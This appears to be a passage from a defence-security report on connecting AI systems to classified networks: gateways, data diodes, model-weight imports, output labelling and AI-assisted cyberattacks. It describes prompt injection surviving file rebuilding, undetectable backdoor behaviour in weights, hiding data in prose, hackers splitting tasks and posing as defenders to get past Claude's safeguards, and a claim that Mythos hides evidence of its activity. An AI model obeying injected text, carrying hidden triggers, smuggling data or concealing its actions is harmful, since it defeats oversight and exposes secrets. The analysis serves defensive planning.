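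The attackers exploited a flaw in the version of SharePoint that organisations run on their own servers. Isolated networks depend on self-hosted software like this because they cannot use a supplier's public cloud. An attacker would first need another way into such a network, but could then exploit the same flaw. If an AI system there retrieved documents from the server, it would read whatever the attacker had put in them.

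### Email that deceives the reader

In spear phishing, the attacker writes to a chosen person, posing as a colleague or a familiar service, and asks them to open a file or log in on a page that looks genuine. This can work even when the software has no flaw. According to USIP's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War*, Charming Kitten, an Iranian group with a long record of phishing, broke into the Google account of a US Navy official. The group also tried to break into the personal accounts of State Department employees but failed.

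If the group used its usual method, the official typed a password into a fake login page. The Navy's own email filters could do little to prevent this because the account was with Google. A stolen personal account can still help an attacker get into a military network, since it shows whom the official writes to and lets the attacker send convincing messages in the official's name.

Training makes people more careful, but one mistake by a busy person can still let an attacker in. Login keys that work only with the genuine website are more reliable, because a fake page gets nothing the attacker can reuse. These keys do not help when a message asks for a document or a payment. The best protection then is to phone the supposed sender.

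### Why some input is impossible to check

Developers have been fixing input flaws for decades, but attackers keep finding new ones. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) explains this with ideas from theoretical computer science. It treats a program's valid inputs as a language with its own grammar. The parser, the code that reads the input, should accept everything that fits the grammar and reject everything else.

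Some input languages are harder to check than others. A parser can check a date or a part number by reading from left to right with a small, fixed amount of memory. If brackets can be nested to any depth, the parser has to keep track of how many are still open, so no fixed amount of memory is enough. SQL allows this kind of nesting, and Sassaman and colleagues found that several published defences against SQL injection used checkers too weak to handle it.

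Some formats can contain whole programs, such as JavaScript in a PDF. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop running, which is known as the halting problem. For the same reason, no checker can correctly determine for every script whether it will do something harmful. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. *The Science of Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2011) attributes a "huge share" of insecurity to formats that force programmers to attempt them.

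Attackers can also exploit differences in how two programs read the same data. In one published attack, the attacker asks a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, to certify a name with a hidden character in the middle. The authority reads the whole name, sees that it ends in a domain the attacker owns, and signs the certificate. A browser that stops reading at the hidden character accepts the certificate as proof that the attacker's site belongs to a well-known company. For complex formats, no general method can establish that two parsers will always agree. This is a problem for security products that inspect a file before the user opens it, because they need to read it exactly as the user's program will.

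This theory explains the problems with PDFs better than it explains the break-ins at the Army and the federal agency, because SQL can be checked and Log4j was working as designed. Sassaman and colleagues also go too far when they rule out any good-enough solution to an undecidable problem. A checker can reject every PDF that contains a script without judging what the script does. This will block some harmless files, but a defence network can often accept that.

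### Simple formats, strict parsers and safer code

Under this theory, each format should be only as powerful as its task requires. A supply system that needs a part number and a quantity should accept those two fields, not a spreadsheet with macros. Gateways between networks can do the same for files by rebuilding them in a simpler form. Users lose some features, and officials may have to persuade allies and contractors to change what they send.

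The parser should also be strict. Internet engineers long followed a maxim by Jon Postel, one of the internet's designers, to "be liberal in what you accept from others". This helped different systems work together, but it also led each program to interpret faulty messages in its own way. Sassaman and colleagues recommend writing down the grammar and using a tool to generate the parser from it, since programmers who write parsers by hand tend to miss cases. However, an old system whose messages have always been slightly wrong will stop working with a strict parser.

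Another precaution is to write the software in a memory-safe language. In C and C++, a program can write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess overwrites whatever comes next, and an attacker who chooses it carefully can take control of the program. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent this, which removes a large class of flaws. But memory safety doesn't stop a program from acting on text that it should only store. Log4j had this flaw even though it is written in Java.

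Formal verification offers the strongest assurance. Engineers write a precise specification of what the software must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input, but it relies on the specification and the assumptions about the hardware being correct.

### The HACMS helicopter trial

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried these methods on a real helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The helicopter can fly with or without a pilot. One of its computers controls the flight, while another, the mission computer, communicates with the ground and handles the camera. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that Boeing's engineers were confident nobody could hack the helicopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer,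 Gacek and colleagues, reports that a red team of professional penetration testers hacked it in less than an hour. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

The original mission computer ran one large application on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how engineers moved the application onto seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code. Computer-checked proofs show that seL4 follows its specification and keeps programs apart, except where the designers allow them to communicate. The engineers first ran the old software unchanged on seL4, then divided it into partitions. They rewrote the most critical parts, including the encryption and the link to the ground, in a memory-safe language called Ivory. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, and the engineers assumed that attackers could break into it.

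The red team then had six weeks to attack the new version, with access to the source code and all the design documents, and failed. DARPA next gave the team control of the camera partition, as if a first attack had already succeeded, and the team could not get further.

In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in flight over Arizona, with a safety pilot on board (DARPA says two pilots). The team used malicious camera software to try to change the route. A second attack came through a USB port that the Little Bird used to store flight data, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). The team compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight's safety.

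This is unusually good evidence because the test favoured the attackers, who were skilled and had compromised the same aircraft before. Boeing's own engineers did most of the conversion, so the method does not require a team of mathematicians on every project. DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving trucks, and a later programme, PROVERS, aims to make them usable by ordinary defence developers, according to Collins Aerospace (2024).

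The trial left out several kinds of attack. The designers assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, so someone who stole that user's identity could still crash the helicopter. They could not prevent radio jamming. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified, and relied on the mission computer to shield it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another type of attack that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach.

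The proofs cover the seL4 core and much of its configuration, but not the whole system, and they exclude timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. They are therefore narrower than DARPA's claim that the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera partition.

Engineers could confine an AI model in the same way as the camera, without proving anything about the model itself. The partition would limit what a compromised model could reach, but it would not make the model's answers true, just as seL4 could not stop the camera software from sending false data to the mission computer. The Little Bird's designers therefore had the mission computer check the camera's data before using it. Such a check is much easier for a set of coordinates than for a paragraph of advice.

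## Moving data and models between networks of different classification

Staff on isolated networks such as SIPRNet and JWICS still need maps, software updates and now AI models from outside. They also have to send information out, such as a warning to an ally or orders for a unit without access to secret systems.

The danger depends on which way the data moves. Security engineers call the more sensitive network the high side and the other the low side. Data going up can carry malware that damages or alters the high side, and data coming down can carry secrets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) also describes a combined attack, in which an attacker sends malware up to collect secrets and gets them out by the return path. An organisation can remove that return path by making the link one-way.

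### Air gaps, data diodes and cross-domain solutions

Behind a true air gap, people carry all the data by hand. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how this often meant burning CDs to move data from unclassified to classified systems. DISA then got approval to use an Amazon Web Services link between its software workshops at IL5 and IL6. An air gap stops an attacker from connecting directly, but malware has often crossed air gaps on USB drives, and a gap does not ensure that anyone inspects what is on the disc.

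A data diode replaces the courier with a link that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, a light source on the low side shines through an optical fibre to a detector on the high side. The high side has no light source, so it can't send anything back over the link, whatever the software does. Most network protocols require the receiver to reply, so a computer on the sending side has to end the normal connection and another on the receiving side has to start a new one.

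A diode that only lets data into a secret network keeps secrets from leaving by that link, but malware can still enter along with legitimate data. An AI system that works with the secret data also cannot consult a search engine or a larger model outside, because its query would have to leave the network. The model therefore has to run on the secret network, and someone has to copy its reference documents there first. This is less convenient than searching the web, but it avoids sending search queries that can reveal what planners are interested in.

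Cross-domain solutions often contain data diodes and add filters, malware scanners and logs. They differ from firewalls, which usually connect networks of the same classification level and block selected traffic. A cross-domain solution should block all data by default and let through only the kinds its rules allow.

Some cross-domain solutions move no files. They let a person on a secret network operate a computer on a less classified network by sending keystrokes and mouse movements down and a picture of the screen up. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), reports that this type has the most units in use. It could let staff on a secret network use an unclassified chatbot without importing files, although a careless user could still type a secret into the prompt. Other solutions transfer files and messages, and some can also change a document's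 classification label.

The last step before data is exported is usually a human release review. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends that a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, review and authorise all data leaving secret and top-secret systems. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), requires a strictly limited list of people who may authorise these exports. A reviewer can judge what a paragraph reveals, which a filter cannot do reliably, but reviewing is slow and reviewers cannot see data hidden inside a complex file.

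### American and British requirements

In the United States, cross-domain solutions must meet requirements called Raise the Bar. The NSA office that maintains them says on its web page, *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, that Raise the Bar covers every such device that protects classified US government information or is for sale abroad. The office keeps the detailed standards on government intranets, so the public cannot check a product against them.

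Adam describes the process from a buyer's side. The NSA's office updates the requirements every year and keeps a list of accepted products, and a device must be on the list before anyone can deploy it. In a full assessment, laboratory testers examine every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. The device then undergoes a further test at the site and needs new accreditation every year. Adapting an existing product is usually quicker and cheaper than building a new one, which takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

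AI companies release new models every few months, so a model may be out of date by the time a new kind of gateway is ready for it. It is usually better to make the AI system produce formats that an approved gateway already handles. However, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that approval for one use does not carry over to another. A gateway that is safe for fixed maintenance messages may be unsafe for an agent's free text. Anyone deciding on a connection should therefore ask which formats and directions the approval covers. Defence and intelligence agencies should have records, since a White House memorandum of January 2022 required them to list their cross-domain solutions, according to Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*.

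Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its approach to cross-domain systems in May 2026. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) advises designers to start from each data flow and its risks, and warns against expecting a single appliance to eliminate those risks. It assumes that attackers can obtain zero-days and combine several attacks. *Cyber security* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that six new design principles replace the old ones for new systems.

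The NCSC is also retiring its earlier patterns for importing and exporting data and plans to publish new ones, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new guidance keeps the main idea of the import pattern, a pipeline of steps that each add some confidence in the data.

### Importing a document

Suppose a contractor emails a repair manual to a base as a PDF, and mechanics need it on SIPRNet. Under the NCSC's import pattern, a computer on the low side first transforms the manual by extracting the text and pictures and writing them in a very simple format. The text becomes a string of permitted characters, and each picture becomes a plain grid of coloured dots. The original file stays on the low side, with any scripts, links and attachments. This computer is the most at risk because it has to interpret a complex file from an outside source,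 so the designers should assume that an attacker will sometimes take control of it.

The simple file then crosses a diode. An attacker who controls the first computer can send anything through but gets no reply, so they cannot see whether an attack has worked or base further commands on the result.

On the other side, a small program verifies the file. It first checks the syntax, meaning that the data fits the format. A picture 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, with three bytes per pixel, must contain exactly 2,400,000 bytes, and the program rejects anything else. It then checks the meaning where it can, for example whether a part number is in the catalogue. Because the format is simple, the verifier can be short enough for experts to examine line by line.

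Finally, a program on SIPRNet builds a new PDF of the manual from the verified text and pictures, so the mechanics get a file that no outsider has written directly.

A scanner that inspected the original PDF would be simpler to install, but it could also give an attacker a way into the network. Everfox, which sells file-rebuilding software, points out that such a scanner has to examine unusual and invalid data in detail, and that an attacker might exploit a flaw in it. Rebuilding also works against malware that no antivirus company has seen before. Tutin, writing for Glasswall, another seller, quotes the NSA's cross-domain office as calling the technique "highly effective at stopping malicious attacks" in government and commercial tests. Both companies have an interest in promoting rebuilding, but its advantage over scanning follows from its design as well as from the tests.

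In the rebuilt file, forms and links stop working, the layout may change, and the author's digital signature no longer matches because the bytes are different. A more serious limitation for AI systems is that rebuilding removes code but keeps the text, because the mechanics need it. If the manual contains an instruction for an AI system to ignore its user, that instruction will probably reach SIPRNet intact.

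### Importing model weights

An AI model is harder to import than a manual, though not because of its size. Engineers call the numbers that training sets in a language model its weights. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Over a one-way link that carries one gigabit per second, the transfer time is:

```
200 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.6 × 10^12 bits
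1.6 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes
```

The actual transfer will take somewhat longer. The receiver cannot request missing data over a diode, so the sender either adds extra data that lets the receiver repair errors or sends the file more than once. Even two full copies would take less than an hour. Carrying the same model by hand would take about 286 ordinary CDs.

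A gateway can make some useful checks on the file. The supplier can sign a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and the receiver can recompute it after the transfer. The gateway can also reject any format that can hold more than numbers, since some model formats can include code that runs when someone loads the file.

These checks show that the right file has arrived, but not what the model will do. A gateway can reject documents that contain scripts, but nobody can write a similar rule for harmful weights, because a single weight means almost nothing by itself and the model's behaviour comes from billions of them working together. Engineers can test the model on many inputs, but it may have hidden behaviour that appears only on an input they never tried, so no scanner can certify that a set of weights is safe.

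Rebuilding a model file does not help much either. A manual is still useful after software strips it down to its text and pictures, but any of a model's weights may matter. The nearest equivalent is perhaps rounding the weights to fewer digits, which engineers often do to save memory. Rounding is meant to preserve the model's behaviour as far as possible, so it may well preserve the unwanted behaviour too. The rounded file also no longer matches the supplier's signature.

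The software that runs the model also needs a separate channel, with checks on the supplier and the signature. GCSB requires agencies to block all executable files and active content from entering a classified domain, which is sensible for documents but would block every software update if administrators applied it to all imports. The software channel's administrators should not let ordinary users send files through it.

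These imports will be frequent. To replace Anthropic's models, an effort Vincent describes as fast-tracked, the Pentagon had to bring other companies' models onto the classified networks, and each later version means another import. A hurried team may treat a clean scan as evidence that the new model is safe. Confining the model from the first day, as the engineers did with the Little Bird's camera software, would be wiser.

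### Labelling and exporting AI output

Users of a model on a classified network will want to share what it writes, but its output can reveal secrets even when it states only public facts. Suppose the model summarises three sources: a top-secret satellite report that only Americans may see, a secret patrol report that British officers may also see, and a public port timetable. The summary states that a certain ship leaves on Tuesday, which is in the timetable. But the model may have picked out this ship because of the satellite report, and an adversary who read the summary could learn what the satellite was watching.

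The traditional rule comes from the Bell-LaPadula model, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to protect secrets. It lets a program read data only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. A program cleared for top-secret data cannot write anything to a secret file, because it may have read top-secret data. The corresponding rule for a summary of mixed sources is to give it the highest level among them and all their special restrictions, and to allow only readers who could see every source. A summary of a top-secret source and one restricted to Americans would be top secret and for Americans only.

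To apply the rule, the software around the model has to count everything the model received, including the user's question, retrieved passages and saved memory, whether or not the answer cites them. Any secrets in the training data count too, because the model may reproduce them. The model should not choose the label. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's main catalogue of these controls, describes a strict form of access control in which a program with access to information may not choose the label on anything it creates. Administrators can exempt a trusted program, but should give it only the privileges it needs.

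Labelling everything at the highest classification among its inputs is easy at first, because software can do it immediately. But the label can later stop a unit on SIPRNet from reading a warning that contains nothing above secret, or keep the warning from an ally entirely. A busy headquarters could soon fill its top-secret network with harmless summaries. The rule is not completely safe either, since several unclassified facts can reveal a secret when combined, and AI systems are good at combining them.

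Alternatively, a person can lower the label after reviewing the summary. This gets information to the people who need it, but takes skilled staff. If an AI system writes 1,000 one-page summaries a day and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for a dozen people. Reviewers may also need to read the sources to see what the summary reveals. Under pressure, they will be tempted to approve whatever looks well written.

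Filters can help, but free text is hard to check. A simple filter searches for forbidden words, such as the code name of an operation, and misses the same secret when it is worded differently. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that word filters alone will not stop deliberate theft, and that there are practically unlimited ways to hide data in other data. A gateway that handles complex data can only reduce how much hidden data gets through.

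A page of ordinary prose can hide enough information to identify any square on the Earth's surface measuring ten metres on each side, and a filter or reviewer would be unlikely to notice anything odd. A writer who chooses between two synonyms can convey one bit, a single yes or no, to a reader who knows the code. The Earth's surface contains about five trillion of these squares, so just 43 such choices are enough to identify any one of them. This matters if an attacker has tampered with the model, or if an insider is helping to write the text.

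Fixed formats leave less room for this. If the ally needs only a ship's name, a port and a date, the system can export those three fields, and the gateway can check each against a list. When staff know in advance who will read a summary, they can also start a new session with no memory of earlier work and give the model only documents that the reader is allowed to see. The summary may leave out something useful, but its classification is much easier to justify. For routine summaries, this seems better than writing at the highest classification and removing material afterwards.

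### The Pentagon's AI classification pilot

A Pentagon pilot will test whether AI can help with classification labels. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the pilot on 5 October 2026. It uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. Lawrence reports that a small deployment is to begin within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the department was introducing the system.

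An original classification decision establishes that a piece of information, such as a missile's range, is secret. People who later write about the missile have to follow that decision. Hundreds of officials have the authority to make these decisions. An Air Force notice in August cited old software, outdated documents, many errors, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

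Human labelling is therefore a poor standard to defend. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling and help allies get information faster. Wallin thought most of the information was probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But Wallin warned that AI could misclassify documents faster, that an adversary might obtain them through an ally with weaker security, and that more declassification would give adversaries more pieces of information to combine. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

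A wrong label does the most harm where a gateway relies on it. Many gateways can decide where a file may go by reading its label, which is much easier than judging its contents. According to the US control catalogue, as reproduced by STIG Viewer, organisations should consider whether a label is accurate, whether anyone could have changed it, and how firmly it is attached to the data. Cryptography can guard against tampering and bind the label to the data, but it cannot make the label accurate. A valid signature on a wrong label makes the gateway more likely to let the file through.

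If ACME labels a secret report as unclassified, such a gateway may send it to NIPRNet, where an AI system might retrieve it and repeat parts of it in answers to other users. The gateway will also keep a harmless report from people who need it if ACME labels it top secret. An error in an original decision would be worse, because everyone who followed it correctly would mislabel their own documents the same way.

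Even if software labelled the whole paper backlog and set the classification too low on only one page in a thousand, 140,000 pages would be under-protected. Officials make such mistakes too, but different officials tend to make different ones, whereas one system may repeat the same mistake on every similar page. An attacker who learned which wording led to a low label could use that wording deliberately.

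If ACME wrongly keeps a report on JWICS, staff can release it later, but they cannot take back one that an adversary has copied from NIPRNet. The pilot should therefore measure labels that are too low separately from those that are too high, since a single accuracy score would not distinguish them. ACME could safely suggest labels, find inconsistencies and raise a classification level without approval. A person should approve any reduction, and gateways should still check the contents and require authorisation for exports.

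## Judging what attackers can do with AI

Anyone connecting an AI system to a defence network has to estimate how skilled its attackers will be. Until recently, few groups outside the intelligence services could put months of expert work into an attack like Stuxnet. AI models now do some of that work in hours, and criminals can download capable ones. It is hard to tell how much this changes the threat, because the most alarming claim comes from a secret test and most of the attacks officials have described were fairly ordinary.

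### The steps that AI speeds up

An intruder first needs a flaw in the software. A language model can look for one by reading a program's code, guessing where it mishandles input and running a test to check. Human experts work in much the same way, but there are too few of them to read most of the code in use. In its 2025 assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to matter most in finding flaws and in writing exploits, the programs or inputs that use a flaw to gain access.

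Writing an exploit usually takes many failed attempts. An AI agent can test each attempt on its own copy of the software, read the error message and adjust. It can also compare the software before and after an update to work out what flaw was fixed, and an attacker can then target everyone who has not installed the update. The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws.

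AI also makes minor flaws more dangerous, because an agent can combine them. For example, a web page might reveal the names of a base's internal servers. One server might still have a test account with an easy password, and that account might have access to an old backup that contains an administrator's password. A security team that rates flaws only one at a time will miss this risk, and might rate each problem as minor and leave them all for months. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that in December the FBI described AI tools that chain small mistakes like these until they have an administrator's control.

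Phishing has become easier and more convincing, as Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* noted in 2025. A model can write to thousands of people in fluent English and, if the attacker has stolen some emails, imitate a colleague's style. Staff can no longer rely on clumsy wording to spot a fake. Login keys tied to the genuine website still work as well as before, as does phoning the supposed sender on a number the recipient already had. An incoming call is now weaker evidence of who is speaking, because AI can imitate voices.

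Once inside a network, intruders look for passwords and move from one computer to the next, which security staff call lateral movement. Much of this work is patient reading of settings and files, which suits an AI agent. It may not need advanced techniques. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

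### What an isolated network still prevents

An AI agent uses the replies it gets to improve its attack. On a public website, it can send a request, read the response and send a better request within a second, so 500 attempts take about eight minutes. If the only way in is a USB stick that someone carries across once a day, 500 attempts take more than a year, unless the attacker can put many of them on the same stick. The attacker gets no replies through a data diode.

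Isolating a network does much less to stop attackers from preparing an attack than from delivering it. Classified networks run many commercial products, and an attacker can buy a copy of one, use AI to search it for flaws and rehearse the attack for months. But someone still has to get the exploit onto the network through a drive, an equipment delivery or a gateway, and attackers need a way to get any stolen documents out. AI can help them persuade a person to carry the drive in.

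An attacker could avoid waiting for replies by sending a model in with the malware. A small open model with eight billion weights, at half a byte each, takes up four gigabytes and fits on an ordinary USB stick. Unlike Stuxnet, malware with its own model could make some decisions on the spot. However, small models are much less capable than the ones in the tests described below, and running one would slow down an office computer. A slow computer led to the discovery of the infection in the Japanese army.

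If the network already has a powerful AI system, the malware doesn't need to include one. It could send prompts to the approved model, which runs on fast servers and may have access to documents that the infected computer can't reach. Anyone connecting a model to an isolated network should therefore decide which programs, as well as which people, may send it prompts.

### The Mythos test on classified systems

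In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. The company gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. US intelligence agencies used Mythos to test their own classified systems.

Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the test public at a Senate hearing on 11 June. While arguing for compulsory testing of new models, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and had needed hours, not weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

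On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, reported in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that this was an exercise by the systems' own defenders and that nobody has claimed an outside breach.

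By then people on social media had turned Warner's remark into a story that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted the remark in The Economist, wrote that taking it literally would be a mistake, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He thought the result surely depended on "using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". Joshi later added that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

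If Warner's version is right, most American classified networks had flaws that a model could exploit before a human security team was likely to react. An attacker who already had a foothold in one of these networks, through a bribed employee or an infected laptop, could take it over in an afternoon. That would be a good reason to stop adding connections until engineers had fixed the flaws. But the tests would not show that Mythos can get into a classified network from the internet, because the agencies already had access to the systems they tested.

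The official's version is less dramatic. Ordinary scanning software can also list flaws in a large network within hours, and many of them turn out to be harmless or out of an attacker's reach. The importance of the result depends on how many flaws were serious and new. The test would also have given the agencies a list of flaws to repair. But the official left open whether Mythos later exploited them, and Anthropic had said before the test that the model could write exploits for critical flaws on its own, as Straight Arrow reports.

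A third possibility is that professional testers, working from accounts inside the networks, went further and faster with Mythos than they would have without it. This would fit Joshi's description and might explain how a general's remark about speed became a senator's remark about breaking in. It would be better evidence of the danger from insiders and stolen accounts than of the danger from outside attacks.

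The public can't choose between these versions with any confidence. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. Nobody has said which systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were, how much the human testers did or whether anyone was trying to stop them. The most important missing fact is how much access the testers started with, because an attack that begins with an administrator's password calls for very different precautions from one that begins with no access.

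The official's account seems more likely than Warner's, since Warner was repeating someone else and Joshi has backed away from the quotation. But the official is a single anonymous source whose government had reason to reassure people. Even if Warner is wrong, a sensible planner could cautiously assume that an attacker with a foothold and a model as good as Mythos will find a usable flaw within a day or so.

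Keeping Anthropic's Mythos models away from attackers would not help much. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in a letter that the models were "quite good" at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good". Many of them said they regularly used other models, including open ones, for security checks.

### Tests with published results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the hardest range in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

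The designers of Zero Energy gave it stronger security controls and did not plant a way in. When designers plant a route, they know the test can be solved. In Zero Energy the models found routes that the designers had not intended, which is much closer to the problem a real attacker faces. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* said that progress of this kind changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

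AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. This was still the right test for a defence network, because a foreign intelligence service may have its own model, or an open one whose safeguards it has removed. American experts estimate that China is six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced models. A network that officials approve today for several years of use will probably face something like Astra without safeguards in that time.

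The result is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary internal network, even a well-run one, to contain an intruder, but it is weaker evidence about networks that an attacker cannot reach.

### Attacks so far

Anthropic described the best-known case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected the campaign two months earlier and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

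Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. It searched for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. To get past Claude's safeguards, the hackers split the job into innocent-looking tasks and told it that it was helping a security company with a defensive test.

The model also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. Some passwords in its results did not work, and some findings it labelled secret were public information, so people had to check its output. The 80 to 90% figure measures the model's share of the labour, and people still picked the targets and approved the main steps. Only Anthropic could see the full record, and it sells AI for cyber defence, so it had some interest in making the case sound important, although it was also admitting that spies had misused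 its product.

Anthropic later reviewed 832 cases of AI-enabled threats from March 2025 to March 2026. Hackers used AI to prepare attacks in 67% of them and were increasingly using it in the later, more difficult stages, according to Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026). The figures may leave out the most careful attackers, because Anthropic can review only the misuse it detects.

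On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using programs that let an AI model operate hacking tools. Security professionals had developed these programs to test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through unauthorised resellers.

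The NCSC said these attackers worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and spent less. It also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) says Mythos already hides evidence of its activity.

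The NCSC was most concerned about ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July. The FBI had issued an alert about it on 13 November and a broader warning about automated attacks on 5 December. The second warning uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as the administration requires. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and their targets included defence and semiconductor companies.

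The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. It published 102 internet addresses linked to the activity but told organisations to check them before blocking any, because cloud companies reassign addresses to new customers. The same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. None of this shows how many attacks succeeded, or whether any reached a classified network.

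ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that a search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels open to the public. About 90% of them first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the program on 8 October, so the removal did little to stop its spread. The count is only a rough measure of that spread, because it includes panels that belong to researchers and legitimate testers and leaves out those that attackers have hidden. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

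These attacks are much less sophisticated than what the best models did in AISI's test, perhaps partly because criminals don't need anything better while so many organisations leave old flaws unpatched. A capable intelligence service would also try to avoid detection, so its attacks may not appear in FBI warnings. The field reports are a good guide to what a public-facing system on NIPRNet faces every day, but they may understate what a determined state could do to a more valuable target.

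### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The usual argument for the attacker is that defenders have to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a network has 200 exploitable flaws and its owners have a 99% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they miss at least one is:

```
1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%
```

AI makes it more likely that an attacker will find the flaw defenders missed. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, adds in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. Defenders often have to persuade people too. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's server, but a security team whose agent crashes its own server has to explain the outage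 to everyone who was using it.

Defenders, however, can search their own code first. They have the source code and design documents, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders remove before release. Software makers are already doing this on a large scale. The team behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Emil Michael gave the same reason for the Pentagon's interest in Mythos, telling reporters he wanted to patch systems "before adversaries get the same ability".

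Jackson Reed, who founded the security start-up Barding Defense, thinks patching won't be enough. In Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*, he argues that criminals will start to behave like state hackers, staying inside a network to spy or alter data. He adds that models that repair code well can still miss an intruder's lateral movement. Reed is developing a product to detect such attacks, but his point is reasonable, because a stolen password works just as well on a fully patched network.

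It is also rare for one flaw to be enough. An attacker who has to pass three barriers, with a one in ten chance at each, will succeed in only one attempt in 1,000. This used to be good protection because few people would try 1,000 times. An agent might, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

```
1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%
```

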